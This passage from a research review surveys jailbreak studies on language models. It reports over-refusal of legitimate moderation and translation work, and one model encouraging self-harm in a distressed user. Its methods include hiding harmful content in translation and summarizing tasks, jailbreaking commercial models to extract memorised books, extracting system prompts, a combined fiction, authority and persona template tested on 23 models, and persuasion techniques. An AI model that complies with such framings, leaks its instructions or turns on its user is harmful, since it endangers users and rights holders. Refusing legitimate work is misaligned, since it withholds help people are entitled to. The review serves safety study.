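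Fu and colleagues attribute the differences to an imbalance in training. Instruction tuning includes many summarizing and translating tasks, while safety training consists mostly of short questions, which would make this a case of mismatched generalization. As this explanation predicts, the models processed long harmful documents more often than short ones in most tasks. *SG-Bench* (2024), a benchmark of safety across task types, also found that models were generally less safe when judging content than when writing freely. But the imbalance doesn't explain why Llama 2 refused translation most often, since instruction tuning covers translation too.

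### Results on newer models

In more recent tests, models produced harmful output most often when asked to translate. Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, used an uncensored model to write 1,357 texts involving hate, harassment, self-harm, sex or violence. They combined each text with each of nine tasks, gave the resulting prompts to nine models, and used OpenAI's moderation classifier to label each response as harmful or not. On average, the models produced harmful output for 51.2% of the texts when translating and 40.0% when summarizing.

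The reversal may come partly from how the two studies counted responses. Fu and colleagues counted every response that wasn't a refusal, whereas Chu and colleagues counted only those the classifier flagged. A faithful translation of a hateful text is itself hateful, but a summary can describe the text in neutral terms.

Some newer models produced harmful output more often than older ones. Across the nine tasks, the average rate was 35.5% for GPT-5.2 and 38.9% for Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 21.7% for the much older GPT-4 Turbo and 4.3% for Llama 3 8B. The researchers warn against treating these rates as estimates for ordinary use, because real requests differ from their test in tone, length and purpose.

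Failure First, a project that tests AI systems adversarially, gave four mid-sized open-weight models the same set of harmful payloads as direct requests and as four kinds of document task. Direct requests succeeded 22.5% of the time, transcription 90%, translation and summarizing 95% each, and filling in a data template 100%. The project reports 240 answers, but its results table covers only 200, or ten for each combination of model and framing. One of the four tested models graded all the answers, including its own.

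That comparison is also complicated because a direct request makes the model write the harmful content, while a translation request may already contain it. Counting both as successful jailbreaks ignores that the outputs may not be equally useful to the user.

### Transforming a text and creating one

If a customer who already has the recipe for a restaurant's secret sauce pastes it into the chat and asks for a French translation, the assistant reveals nothing new. If the customer instead pastes in a shopping list with the quantities left blank and asks the assistant to fill them in, the assistant gives the secret away by doing so. Both requests look like clerical work, but only the second requires the assistant to supply missing information. Translating the assistant's hidden instructions also gives the secret away, because the customer never had that text.

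Chu and colleagues designed their tasks to vary in how much the model had to contribute:

| Main source of the content | Task | Harmful output, average of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| The supplied text | Translating | 51.2% |
| The supplied text | Summarizing | 40.0% |
| The supplied text | Polishing | 31.9% |
| Both | Explaining | 35.2% |
| Both | Writing a story | 32.5% |
| Both | Extending the text | 26.8% |
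| The model's own knowledge | Disseminating the message | 14.5% |
| The model's own knowledge | Writing in a given style | 9.5% |
| The model's own knowledge | Writing on the same topic | 7.1% |

The rates fall as the model has to contribute more. The classifier could again explain part of this, since it will tend to flag output that repeats harmful text. A smaller test kept the goal constant and had people label the answers. Models were asked to write posts about a fictional character based on a hateful text, using either that text alone or their own knowledge as well. GPT-4 Turbo's rate of harmful posts was 31.9 percentage points higher when it could use only the supplied text. Refusal training therefore seems to do more to stop a model from adding harmful content than from repeating what it was given.

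That order of priorities is reasonable for safety, but transforming a harmful text can still make it more harmful. A summary can pull the usable steps out of a long, confusing manual, and polishing can make propaganda more persuasive. Chu and colleagues give the example of a text on ways to bully people, which could do harm in French-speaking communities if a model translated it into French.

The risk of translating a harmful text also depends on the kind of harm. A user who can already read a text containing dangerous information gains little from a translation. Translating propaganda is still risky when the user already has the text, because it creates new propaganda for a new audience.

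Changing a list into a table only rearranges what the user submitted. Filling in the empty fields of a template can also look like formatting, but it may require the model to supply exactly the information it would refuse to give in a direct answer. A safeguard that allowed all formatting tasks would allow both.

### Whether form displaces content

Rafiei Oskooei and Aktas (2025), in *BreakFun*, suggest that failures of this second kind happen because a model given a technical, complicated and well-formed task concentrates on getting the structure right and may overlook what the content means. Their jailbreak presents a harmful request as an exercise in structured data. On three open-weight models, it succeeded 94% of the time on average, and 35% when they removed the structure.

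They also asked models to judge whether a prompt was harmful instead of carrying it out. The models caught more harmful prompts when they first wrote out the readable text separately from the surrounding code. This suggests that a prompt's structure can hide harm even from a model asked only to look for it. Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2025), in *The TIP of the Iceberg*, report a related weakness in six models, including GPT-4o, which produced prohibited content when it was hidden inside a puzzle-like task.

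Both BreakFun tests measure behavior, as Rafiei Oskooei and Aktas acknowledge. They show that a prompt's structure affects the model's behavior, but not that it does so by drawing attention away from the content. The same result could occur because structured prompts are less like the examples used in refusal training.

Chu and colleagues gave six models 94 hateful texts to translate and, in one version, told them to check the text for safety first. With the check, five of the models produced harmful translations less than 5% of the time, and the rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 100% to 27.7%. The models' responses were consistent with the results of their own checks in more than 93.5% of cases. Telling the models not to check made little difference for most of them, which suggests they were not checking by default.

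These models could evidently recognize the harm when told to look for it. The researchers conclude that, when not told to, the models often translate harmful text without noticing that it is harmful. However, an instruction to check for safety also suggests that the user would accept a refusal. A model might have recognized the harm but considered translation permissible until it was told to check.

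Evidence from inside models is limited. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, studied the activations of Llama 3.1 8B across five tasks. In the middle layers, activations grouped clearly by task and only weakly by whether the model would refuse. A simple classifier could identify the task with 99% accuracy by the sixth layer. So the model represents the type of task early and strongly, as the explanation requires, though partly because all requests for a given task used the same template.

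The most direct support comes from the measurements by Chua and colleagues described earlier, in which hiding a request in computer code suppressed the same model's internal signal of harm. None of these experiments measured that signal while a model translated or summarized a harmful document. The explanation therefore has some support from both behavioral and internal evidence for structured formats, but only from behavioral evidence for ordinary document tasks.

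### Is processing harmful text a failure?

Chu and colleagues compare the model to a professional translator, and by this standard it should stop when it finds harmful content, whatever the task. They cite the code of ethics of the International Association of Professional Translators and Interpreters, which they say requires members to refuse material that could harm the public interest. They also point to the case of Mehanna, an American who, among other activities, translated extremist books and videos and was convicted of providing material support to Al Qaeda.

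Maskey and colleagues assume the opposite. They classify a refusal to translate a sensitive sentence, or to judge its tone, as over-refusal, because the task is legitimate and the model isn't acting on the sentence. Many people need such work done, including content moderators who sort threats and abuse and historians who read the propaganda of the movements they study. A tool that refuses whenever a text is hateful can't help them with this material.

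The two sides disagree less than their labels suggest, because they tested different material. Maskey and colleagues used mostly short requests or questions, and translating a question about how to make a poison provides no recipe. Chu and colleagues used finished passages of abuse, threats and self-harm content, averaging about 311 tokens. They report that over-refusal did not arise in their test because the texts were so severe that a model should not process them even for educational purposes. That is a policy judgment that a moderator or historian could reasonably reject.

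OpenAI's Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for how its models should behave, takes a position between the two. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's summary of the 2025 version in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the rules allow a model to transform restricted content, which includes dangerous information and sensitive personal data, but forbid even transforming sexual content involving minors.

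Some of what Chu and colleagues count as unsafe may therefore be behavior a developer intended. Their categories don't match OpenAI's restricted category closely enough to tell how much. The higher rate for GPT-5.2 than for GPT-4 Turbo is only weak evidence that OpenAI's safety training got worse, since the company may have wanted fewer refusals of this kind.

### Training refusal across tasks

If safety training covers too few kinds of task, the obvious repair is to add more. Chu and colleagues looked through 500 examples from a widely used public dataset for safety training and found none that resembled translating a harmful text. In *Cross-Task Defense*, Fu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), a group that overlaps with the authors of the summarization study, tried adding the missing kind. They trained Llama 1 and Llama 2, each with 7 billion parameters, on up to 2,000 harmful documents paired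 with a task instruction and a refusal. To preserve usefulness, they mixed in 20,000 ordinary requests with helpful answers. Training adjusted the model to increase

Σ log P(helpful answer | ordinary request) + Σ log P(refusal | task, harmful document)

The first sum rewards helpfulness and the second rewards refusal. In one version, the researchers put all the refusals in a single task, and in another they divided the same number among five tasks.

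Refusals learned on one task partly carried over to others. After training on 10 examples of refusing to summarize, Llama 2 still processed 93.5% of harmful documents under the other four tasks. The figure fell to 38.0% with 500 examples but rose to 46.3% with 2,000. The researchers conclude that summarizing is the best single task to train on. That holds for Llama 2 at 500 examples, where it still processed between 54.3% and 62.3% of harmful documents after training on any of the other tasks. For Llama 1, summarizing was the worst choice at 500 examples and became the best only at 2,000.

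The effect on legitimate work differed sharply between the models. This table shows how many harmless documents each would still summarize after training on 500 refusals:

| Model | Tasks in the refusal training | Harmless documents from a safety dataset | News articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | Summarizing only | 92% | 82% |
| Llama 1 | Five tasks | 83% | 29% |
| Llama 2 | Summarizing only | 93% | 97% |
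| Llama 2 | Five tasks | 87% | 96% |

Spreading the refusal examples over five tasks made Llama 1 reject most news articles, as though it had learned to refuse documents in general. Llama 2 kept nearly all its usefulness on news. Both models are long obsolete, but their results show that the same training data can produce fairly precise refusals in one model and crude ones in another. Neither test set included harmful text that someone had a good reason to process. The training teaches the model to refuse all harmful text, including when a moderator submits it.

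Over-refusal also affects other unfamiliar kinds of input. *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (2025) tested models that accept images as well as text and found that a Claude Sonnet model refused 69.44% of safe inputs.

Maskey and colleagues looked for a way to correct mistaken refusals without retraining. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the general refusal direction reduced proper refusals more than mistaken ones. Mistaken refusals took a different form in each task, and a separate adjustment for each task eliminated them while reducing proper refusals less. The researchers demonstrated this on only one small model.

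A company that runs a moderation service could instead tell the model in its system prompt to expect harmful text. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), which covered 13 models, changing the system prompt reliably altered how readily they refused, but had a smaller and less consistent effect on how well they distinguished safe requests from unsafe ones. The company would therefore probably get fewer refusals of every kind, including the ones it wanted to keep.

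*Safety for Whom?* (2026) creates training pairs of requests on the same topic. The model learns to answer the one that asks for facts, history or explanation and to refuse the one that asks for something like propaganda, incitement or targeted manipulation. This keeps the model from learning to refuse because of the topic, but it depends on the two requests being different, and a historian and a recruiter who want the same pamphlet translated can send identical requests.

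## Extracting memorised books by asking for a continuation

A request to continue a novel, unlike a request to translate a document, gives the model only a sentence or two of the text and leaves it to supply the rest. If the model memorised the novel during training, a request that looks like ordinary writing help can get it to reproduce long copyrighted passages. Success is easier to judge than for most jailbreaks, because researchers can compare the output with the book word by word.

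### Memorization and the standard test

A model has memorised a piece of training text if its parameters encode that text in some form. Models memorise only part of their training data. Nobody can read the text directly from the parameters, so researchers prompt the model and see what it produces. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual test, in which researchers take 100 tokens of known training text, give the model the first 50 (about 38 words) and check whether it produces the next 50 exactly.

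The length of the match matters because a model can also guess the right words. Suppose, for illustration, that a model guesses each next word of a book it has never seen correctly half the time. It would get five words in a row right about 3% of the time (0.5^5), but 38 in a row only about once in 275 billion attempts. So only a long exact match is strong evidence of memorization. The lack of a match is much weaker evidence that the model hasn't memorized the passage, because a different prompt might still extract it.

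### Why chat models seem to have lost the text

A pretrained model continues whatever text it receives, so giving it the start of a passage is a suitable test of whether it has memorized the rest. After instruction tuning, a model given half a paragraph may instead respond with a comment or a question about what the user wants. Developers also train models to decline requests for copyrighted text. This training makes a model less likely to output a memorized passage, but the passage mostly stays in the parameters, as other pretraining material does.

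Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, measured how much of the wording of the same books Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B could reproduce at different stages of its training. The pretrained version reproduced up to 92%, and the instruction-tuned version 10.5% to 24.5%. After further training on novels by Haruki Murakami, the instruction-tuned model reproduced 49.7% to 80.3% of books by other authors. The measure counts matches as short as five words, so the absolute figures are probably too high. But the Murakami novels did not contain the text of the other books, so any long passages that reappeared must have survived instruction tuning.

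In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues got ChatGPT to output training text, an early demonstration on a commercial chatbot. They used repetitive prompts unrelated to the passages that came out. They counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens with a large collection of web text, and the longest was just over 4,000 characters, according to Ahmed and colleagues. This showed that chat models could leak fragments of their training text, but not whether someone could extract a book of their choice.

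### Continuing a novel in two phases

In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract memorised books from four commercial models: Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3. All four have since been superseded. They chose eleven books still under copyright in the US and two in the public domain, mostly because earlier work had found that a Llama model had heavily memorised them. As a control, they added a novel published in July 2025, after the models' training data ended.

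In the first phase, the researchers split the opening sentence or two of a book into a prefix and a withheld remainder, then gave the model the prefix and asked it to continue the original text. The attempt passed if a single unbroken run of words in the answer matched at least 60% of the remainder. They used this test only to decide whether to continue to the next phase, and did not count a pass as extraction.

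Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the plain request. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers added a jailbreak that resubmits the instruction with random changes to its spelling and layout until one version works, with a limit of 10,000 attempts per book. Since this jailbreak scrambles the request instead of presenting it as another task, only the Gemini and Grok results show what a continuation request can do by itself.

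In the second phase, the researchers repeatedly asked the model to continue. They stopped when it refused, when it signaled the end of the book, or when they reached a fixed number of requests. The prefix was the only text from the book that they supplied. Once a model had begun, it usually kept going, often for hundreds of requests. Fu and colleagues had seen a similar pattern with harmful documents, where complying with one task made later refusals less likely. The book experiments did not test for that effect.

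### Near-verbatim recall

Over tens of thousands of words, even a very good copy contains small differences, so requiring an exact match would be too strict. Counting every shared phrase would be too lenient. Ahmed and colleagues therefore count only long passages that match almost word for word. If m is the number of matching words in those passages and |B| is the number of words in the book, then

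near-verbatim recall = m / |B|

Suppose an invented book has 1,000 words, and the model's output matches it in four runs of 60, 50, 40 and 30 words. One differing word separates the first two runs, eight separate the second and third, and 300 separate the third and fourth. The calculation takes two passes:

1. Join runs with a gap of at most two words, then discard anything shorter than 20 words. The first two runs become one of 110 words, and the runs of 40 and 30 remain.
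2. Join runs with a gap of at most ten words, then discard anything shorter than 100 words. The runs of 110 and 40 become one of 150, and the run of 30 drops out.

Recall is 150 / 1,000, or 15%. The differing words inside the joined passage don't count, and the gaps must be of similar length in both texts. In a real example from *Frankenstein*, six runs combined into a passage of 141 matching words, or 150 words including the gaps. The measure can miss copying, because passages that the model produces in the wrong order may not count.

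### One novel and the other twelve

The highest figures for all four models together came from *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

| Model | Jailbreak attempts before it complied | Near-verbatim recall | Longest passage, in words | Cost of the second phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None needed | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None needed | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
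| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

These figures do not rank the models by how much they memorized. Ahmed and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each model, partly to avoid triggering output filters, and mostly report the best run. GPT-4.1's low score came from a refusal at the end of the first chapter. When the researchers started again at the beginning of each chapter and retried after refusals, they recovered more text. The same request sometimes failed and then succeeded after a delay. GPT-4.1 had therefore memorized more than the 4.0% suggests, although this method also required the researchers to supply more text from the book.

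Most of the experiments on the other copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the main exception, with at least 94% of four books: *Frankenstein*, *The Great Gatsby*, and two that were under copyright in the US, the Harry Potter novel and *1984*. Three more books yielded at least 32%. No model got past the first phase with the romance novel *The Duchess War* or with the control novel. The control result is what should happen if the method detects memorization.

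A low percentage can still be a lot of text. Grok 3's 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* came to about 3,700 words. Output that scores zero can still be related to the book. GPT-4.1 scored exactly 0% on the same novel, but it wrote new scenes with the book's characters and events. Copyright can cover more than word-for-word copying, so such text may matter legally even though it is weak evidence of memorisation.

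The Harry Potter result may not be typical of books in general, because the researchers deliberately looked for memorized books and famous books seem easier to extract. *RECAP* (Duarte, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that copyrighted books with higher sales tended to be slightly easier to extract. A model also has more chances to learn the wording of a book that many websites quote.

Ahmed and colleagues reported their results to the four companies on September 9, 2025, and waited 90 days before publishing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the report. By November 29, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's chat interface, but companies routinely retire old models, and nothing shows that the disclosure was the reason. When the 90 days ended on December 9, the method still worked on some of the systems.

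### Asking for recall and giving feedback

Duarte and colleagues presented the task as a test of the model's recall. For each passage, the model received the chapter title, a list of characters, a summary and the first sentence, and was asked to reproduce the rest. If it refused, the system switched to a fixed jailbreak prompt. A second model then compared the attempt with the real passage and described what was missing or wrong, but was instructed not to quote the original. The first model could try again up to five times.

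They tested four models on 15 public-domain books, 15 copyrighted bestsellers and five books too recent to be in the training data. Their main score, ROUGE-L, is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with other words allowed in between. It runs from 0 to 1 and gives some credit for loose resemblance, so it can't be compared directly with near-verbatim recall. The averages across the four models show how much each step added:

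| Method | Public-domain books | Copyrighted books |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing a prefix | 0.133 | 0.088 |
| Recalling a passage from a description | 0.393 | 0.258 |
| The same, with a jailbreak after refusals | 0.509 | 0.366 |
| The same, with feedback as well | 0.621 | 0.460 |

Changing the task from continuation to recall nearly tripled the scores, but not all of the increase came from the new framing, because the description also gave the model more information about the passage. Feedback could leak information too. Nearly half the passages did not improve with it, and most of the gains came in the first round. These hints alone do not explain the large results, because the full method extracted at most one passage per model from each of the five recent books, but about 3,000 from the first Harry Potter book with Claude 3.7, compared with 75 for the best earlier method. Each extracted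 passage was 40 tokens with no more than five errors.

A low continuation score from a single prompt is weak evidence that a model has not memorized a book. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged just 0.027 on copyrighted books in this study, but it reproduced three quarters of a Harry Potter novel for Ahmed and colleagues, who chose books that were likely to work, adjusted Gemini's settings and kept asking for more.

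### The dispute over fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, is another way around refusals. Liu and colleagues split books into excerpts of 300 to 500 words and had GPT-4o summarize each one. They then trained GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand such summaries into full prose in the author's style. A company building a writing assistant might train a model similarly. After training, they gave the models summaries of excerpts from books that were not in the fine-tuning data and generated 100 versions of each excerpt.

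Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o never reproduced more than 26 words in a row from any of the 81 test books. After fine-tuning, the longest run from any of the three models exceeded 460 words. Training only on Murakami's novels was enough to extract text by more than 30 other authors, and training on Virginia Woolf's novels worked about as well in a test on *The Handmaid's Tale*. Training on machine-written stories had much less effect.

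The most widely noticed result was that the models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. To measure this, the researchers looked for every run of at least five words that a generated text shared with the book. They removed five-word phrases that also appeared in the prompt, combined the remaining matches from all the generated texts, and calculated the share of the book's words they covered. They concluded that the models' parameters store copies of the books and that safety training only hides them.

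In September 2026, Cooper (2026) published *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, a reply that called this measurement invalid. Cooper was also an author of the study of four commercial models, and wrote the reply after current and prospective plaintiffs asked about using the fine-tuning study in court. The reply accepts that fine-tuning can reveal memorized text and that the runs of hundreds of words are genuine. It objects to the coverage figure for several reasons:

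- Five words are too few. The usual minimum is about 37, and 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model had coverage of 20% to 51% without a single run longer than 20 words from one attempt at the matching excerpt.
- The summaries can leak the answer. If a summary mentions two characters and a trip to a marsh, a model may write the book's exact sentence about the trip just by putting those pieces together. Removing five-word phrases does not prevent this.
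- The study did not run the full procedure on books that came out after the models' training. Without that, nobody knows how much coverage the method would find where there is nothing to remember.

In one of the study's own comparisons, fine-tuning GPT-4o on machine-written stories raised its coverage of *The Handmaid's Tale* from 6.3% to 19.4%, but the longest run stayed at 18 words. Liu and colleagues described this as almost no extraction. Cooper points out that 19.4% coverage therefore can't also mean that a model has memorized a fifth of a book.

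A version of the fine-tuning paper that breaks the matches down by length supports much of this criticism. When the researchers trained on one author and tested on others, 76.6% of the covered words were in runs of five to nine words and 5.6% were in runs of at least 50. Average coverage was 48.5%, so the longer runs made up roughly 3% of a typical book. But some books were far above the average. With GPT-4o, runs of at least 50 words covered 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*, far more than chance could explain.

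Liu and colleagues also measured how much coverage arises by chance. Text generated for one book covered 11.1% of an unrelated book on average, well below their main results. This helps with the objection about common phrases but not the one about leakage from the summaries, because the summaries in that test described a different book. The evidence shows that fine-tuning can lead models to reproduce long memorized passages, and most of *Coraline*, but it does not establish that models have memorized 85–90% of many books.

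The two sides also disagree about what the results mean for authors. Liu and colleagues argue that users could easily extract text and use it in place of the original. Cooper replies that the output is a collection of fragments that nobody could put in order without the book, and that writing the summaries also requires the book. Cooper estimates that generating the GPT-4o text alone cost about $11,500, or around $140 for each of the 81 books.

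### Why ease of extraction matters in copyright cases

In the United States, companies defend training on copyrighted books as fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission. Two 2025 rulings, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, found that training could qualify, with limits. Ahmed and colleagues note that the authors who sued in these cases had no strong evidence that the models could output substantial parts of their books. Such evidence could weaken a fair-use defense, because people might get a book from a chatbot instead of buying it.

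The effort needed to extract the text affects that argument. If a plain request is enough, ordinary users can obtain the text and the company's safeguards look inadequate. If it takes thousands of jailbreak attempts, the company can say that the user caused the copying, and that buying the book would be easier than spending $120 to extract it. The Gemini and Grok results are harder to dismiss on these grounds, because extraction required no jailbreak and cost less than $10. Liu and colleagues cite a related view from the US Copyright Office that the amount a company copied counts less heavily against it when effective safeguards limit what the model can output.

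A German court considered these questions in *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a case about song lyrics brought by a German organization that collects royalties for musicians. In November 2025 the court ruled against OpenAI, finding that both the lyrics in the model's answers and the lyrics memorized inside the model could be infringing copies. Simple prompts had been enough to produce the lyrics. OpenAI's appeal was still pending when Ahmed and colleagues published their study in January 2026.

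In a separate case, a court has since accepted the idea that a model itself contains copies. On July 31, 2026, the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA against Suno, an American company whose AI generates music. *Munich Court Rules Against Suno in AI Music Copyright Dispute with GEMA*, in The Munich Eye, reports that Suno may no longer produce close imitations of six German songs without permission. Suno also owes damages, according to Rath's *Klage der Gema* (2026). The court reasoned that if a song can come out of the model, the model must contain a copy. It compared the model to an MP3 file, which also stores music imperfectly, according to *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), an article in The Freelance, a journalists' union newsletter.

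England's High Court had reached the opposite conclusion in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* in 2025, finding that an image generator did not store its training data. Copyright law is national, so a company that trained its model in the United States could argue that no copying took place in Britain. But if the model itself contains copies, Liu and colleagues argue, offering it in Britain could make those copies subject to British law. Extraction studies can provide evidence that a model contains a text, but each country's courts must decide whether that makes the model legally a copy.

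### Extracting hidden instructions

The full text of a system prompt is in the model's context, so the model only needs to repeat it, rather than recall it from its parameters as it would a memorised book. Das, Amini and Wu (2025), in *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, tested how easily users can extract system prompts, using three public collections of prompts, five models and three kinds of request. One kind places the request for the hidden text among harmless questions.

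They counted an extraction as successful if the answer and the system prompt had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9. This score compares numerical representations of the two texts and is close to 1 when the texts are nearly the same. They also counted exact copies. In one test with the best-performing request, Llama 3 copied the system prompt exactly 87% of the time.

They then tried three defenses. The first adds an instruction to keep the system prompt secret. The second, a "sandwich" defense, puts such instructions both before and after the system prompt. The third is a filter outside the model that compares each answer with the system prompt and replaces the answer if they share too much text. The table gives the highest success rate for each model across all requests and collections:

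| Model | No defense | Added instruction | Instructions before and after | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8B) | 99.0% | 16.5% | 5.0% | 32.3% |
| Falcon 3 (7B) | 95.2% | 78.7% | 6.0% | 7.5% |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 89.4% | 74.5% | 68.0% | 20.9% |
| GPT-4 | 99.2% | 0% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.0% | 0% | 0% | 2.0% |

The filter was the most consistent defense because it didn't depend on the model obeying an instruction. Its worst result, 32.3%, came from a collection of very short system prompts. Added instructions worked well on the two OpenAI models and badly on Gemma 2. The paper's references suggest that this was TxGemma, a version adapted for drug research, so ordinary Gemma models might do better. The figures for the single added instruction also need caution because, for each model and collection, they are identical to the last decimal for all three kinds of request. That would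 be very unlikely if the researchers had measured each kind separately.

Das and colleagues attribute the leaks mainly to instruction tuning. They conclude that short system prompts are more vulnerable than long ones, but GPT-4.1 does not fit that pattern. Its highest leak rate was 80% for the long prompts, compared with 67.5% and 40.9% for the two collections of short prompts.

All three kinds of request were meant to produce a word-for-word copy, which is the easiest kind of leak for the filter to detect. Other researchers have extracted system prompts by asking for a translation. A French version of the restaurant assistant's instructions would share almost no text with the English original, so it would probably get past the filter.

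## Fiction, role and authority: one combined framing tested on 23 models

Fictional scenes, assigned roles and claims of authority change who seems to be asking and why. Jailbreaks often mix several of these, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributes. In September 2026, an independent researcher published results from testing one such mixture on 23 models. The researcher withheld the prompt because it was a reusable template that worked with almost any harmful request.

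### A research tool that worked as a jailbreak

The prompt began as a tool for safety research. In August 2025 the researcher was building monitors to detect AI agents that secretly misbehave, and needed realistic examples to train the monitors. One model wrote records of misbehaving agents, and a second judged how realistic they were. In September the researcher wondered whether someone could misuse the instructions given to the first model. After two to three hours of changes, the instructions reliably drew harmful answers from one model. In about three days of testing, they worked on three of the four leading models of the time.

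The template combined claimed authority, fiction presented as synthetic data, an assigned persona and a structured format. Other researchers had already documented each of these framings.

The main test used 179 requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives and cyberattacks. The 23 models came from seven companies, not including OpenAI. The researcher sent each request both directly and inside the template. Where a model allowed it, the researcher tested it both at a high reasoning setting and with reasoning off or at the minimum. Claude Sonnet 4 graded the answers using StrongREJECT's method, and only a perfect score counted as a success.

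On the nine most vulnerable models, the template succeeded for between 84% and 100% of the requests. It never succeeded on three recent Anthropic models. This table gives the number of successes out of 179 for a selection of the models:

| Model | Developer | Little or no reasoning | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 179 | Not tested |
| Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 5 (each) | Anthropic | 0 | 0 |
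| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 178 | 174 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | 178 | 42 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 36 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 164 | 177 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 61 | 45 |
| Grok 4 Fast | xAI | 31 | 54 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | 0 | 1 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | Meta | 1 | 0 |

Reasoning usually helped models resist the jailbreak, Kimi K2.5 most of all. In at least 86% of Kimi K3's reasoning records, the model explicitly identified the prompt as a jailbreak attempt. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4 Fast did worse with reasoning. Summaries of the Gemini 2.5 models' reasoning suggest that the jailbreak worked immediately and that the models used the extra reasoning to make the harmful answer more detailed.

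The template could also increase refusals. Opus 4.6 answered 15 of the requests when the researcher asked directly, mostly describing the information as public knowledge, but it answered none inside the template. For that model, the template seems to have been a stronger warning sign than the request itself.

More than one safeguard produced the zeros. About half the requests to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 5 returned no text, which suggests that a separate classifier blocked them. Haiku 4.5 never returned an empty response, so its own training was more likely responsible, although a classifier can also send a short refusal. Meta's service blocked 114 of the requests to Muse Spark 1.1 when the model ran without reasoning, and all 179 when it ran with reasoning.

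Across all models and settings, the template also succeeded more often for cyberattack requests (47%) than for the others (37%). The gap was widest for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which, with little reasoning, answered 26 of the 29 cyberattack requests but only 35 of the other 150.

### What each ingredient contributed

To test which parts of the template mattered, the researcher removed each of its six components in turn and repeated the test without model reasoning. Removing the most important component cut the success rate on Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 98 percentage points, nearly to zero, but Gemini 2.5 Pro still complied with 47% of the requests. Five of the components affected the results for at least one model. Removing the sixth made no difference for any model, which surprised the researcher.

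The models therefore had different weaknesses, and a combination can work on many of them because each model needs to be vulnerable to only some of its parts. A test that tries familiar framings one at a time could miss this combined effect. The published account does not identify the components, so readers cannot tell whether authority, persona or fiction had the largest effect. Removing a component also shortened the prompt, which may itself have affected the results. The test did not include the most recent models.

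The main results come from one run of one version of the template. An automated check suggested that about 1% of the answers counted as successes were wrongly scored, including the one success recorded for Muse Spark 1.1. A biologist at the biosecurity organization SecureBio reviewed some biological answers from Gemini and Grok and found that they sometimes had gaps or scientific errors but still gave extensive detail that someone could act on.

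Zero successes in one run also doesn't prove that a model is immune. If every request independently had a 1.7% chance of succeeding, all 179 would still fail about 5% of the time (0.983^179). A model that resists one template may also be vulnerable to others. Grok 4.5 complied only once in this test, but the research organization FAR.AI reports in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that it broke the model's safeguards for less than $300.

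In a less formal trial, the researcher changed the template to make the model work against its user. When a user then described being in distress, Gemini 2.5 Pro encouraged them to harm themselves. Someone who controls the software between the user and the model could use the template against the user by wrapping their innocent messages in it without their knowledge.

### Persuasion on its own

In 2025, a group at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School ran controlled experiments on persuasion in 28,000 conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. The two requests, which the model was supposed to decline, were to insult the user and to explain how to make a regulated drug. Each persuasive message used one of seven principles from research on human persuasion, such as authority, reciprocity and scarcity, and had a matching control message without it. The model complied with 33.3% of the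 control messages and 72.0% of the persuasive ones.

Because the controls were matched, this is good evidence that persuasion itself had an effect. But the model already complied a third of the time without persuasion, and an insult is much less serious than the weapons requests in the 23-model study. The result may therefore apply more to refusals that were weak to begin with than to the ones developers work hardest to protect.

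Penn Today's *How basic persuasion can bypass AI safeguards*, published in July 2026, describes a later paper in which the group tested models from three leading developers, including OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. Lennart Meincke, one of the researchers, concluded that basic persuasion techniques can get past a model's protections. The low success rates in the red-team study of Anthropic's models suggest that the effect can be much smaller on stronger models.

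The reason persuasion works on language models is uncertain. Models learn from text in which people often defer to experts and return favors, so they could reproduce those patterns without the motives behind them. A claim of authority can also be relevant information. A pharmacist has reasons to ask about drugs that most people don't, and a model that ignored everything users say about themselves would be less useful. But models usually can't check such claims.

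### Requests written as verse

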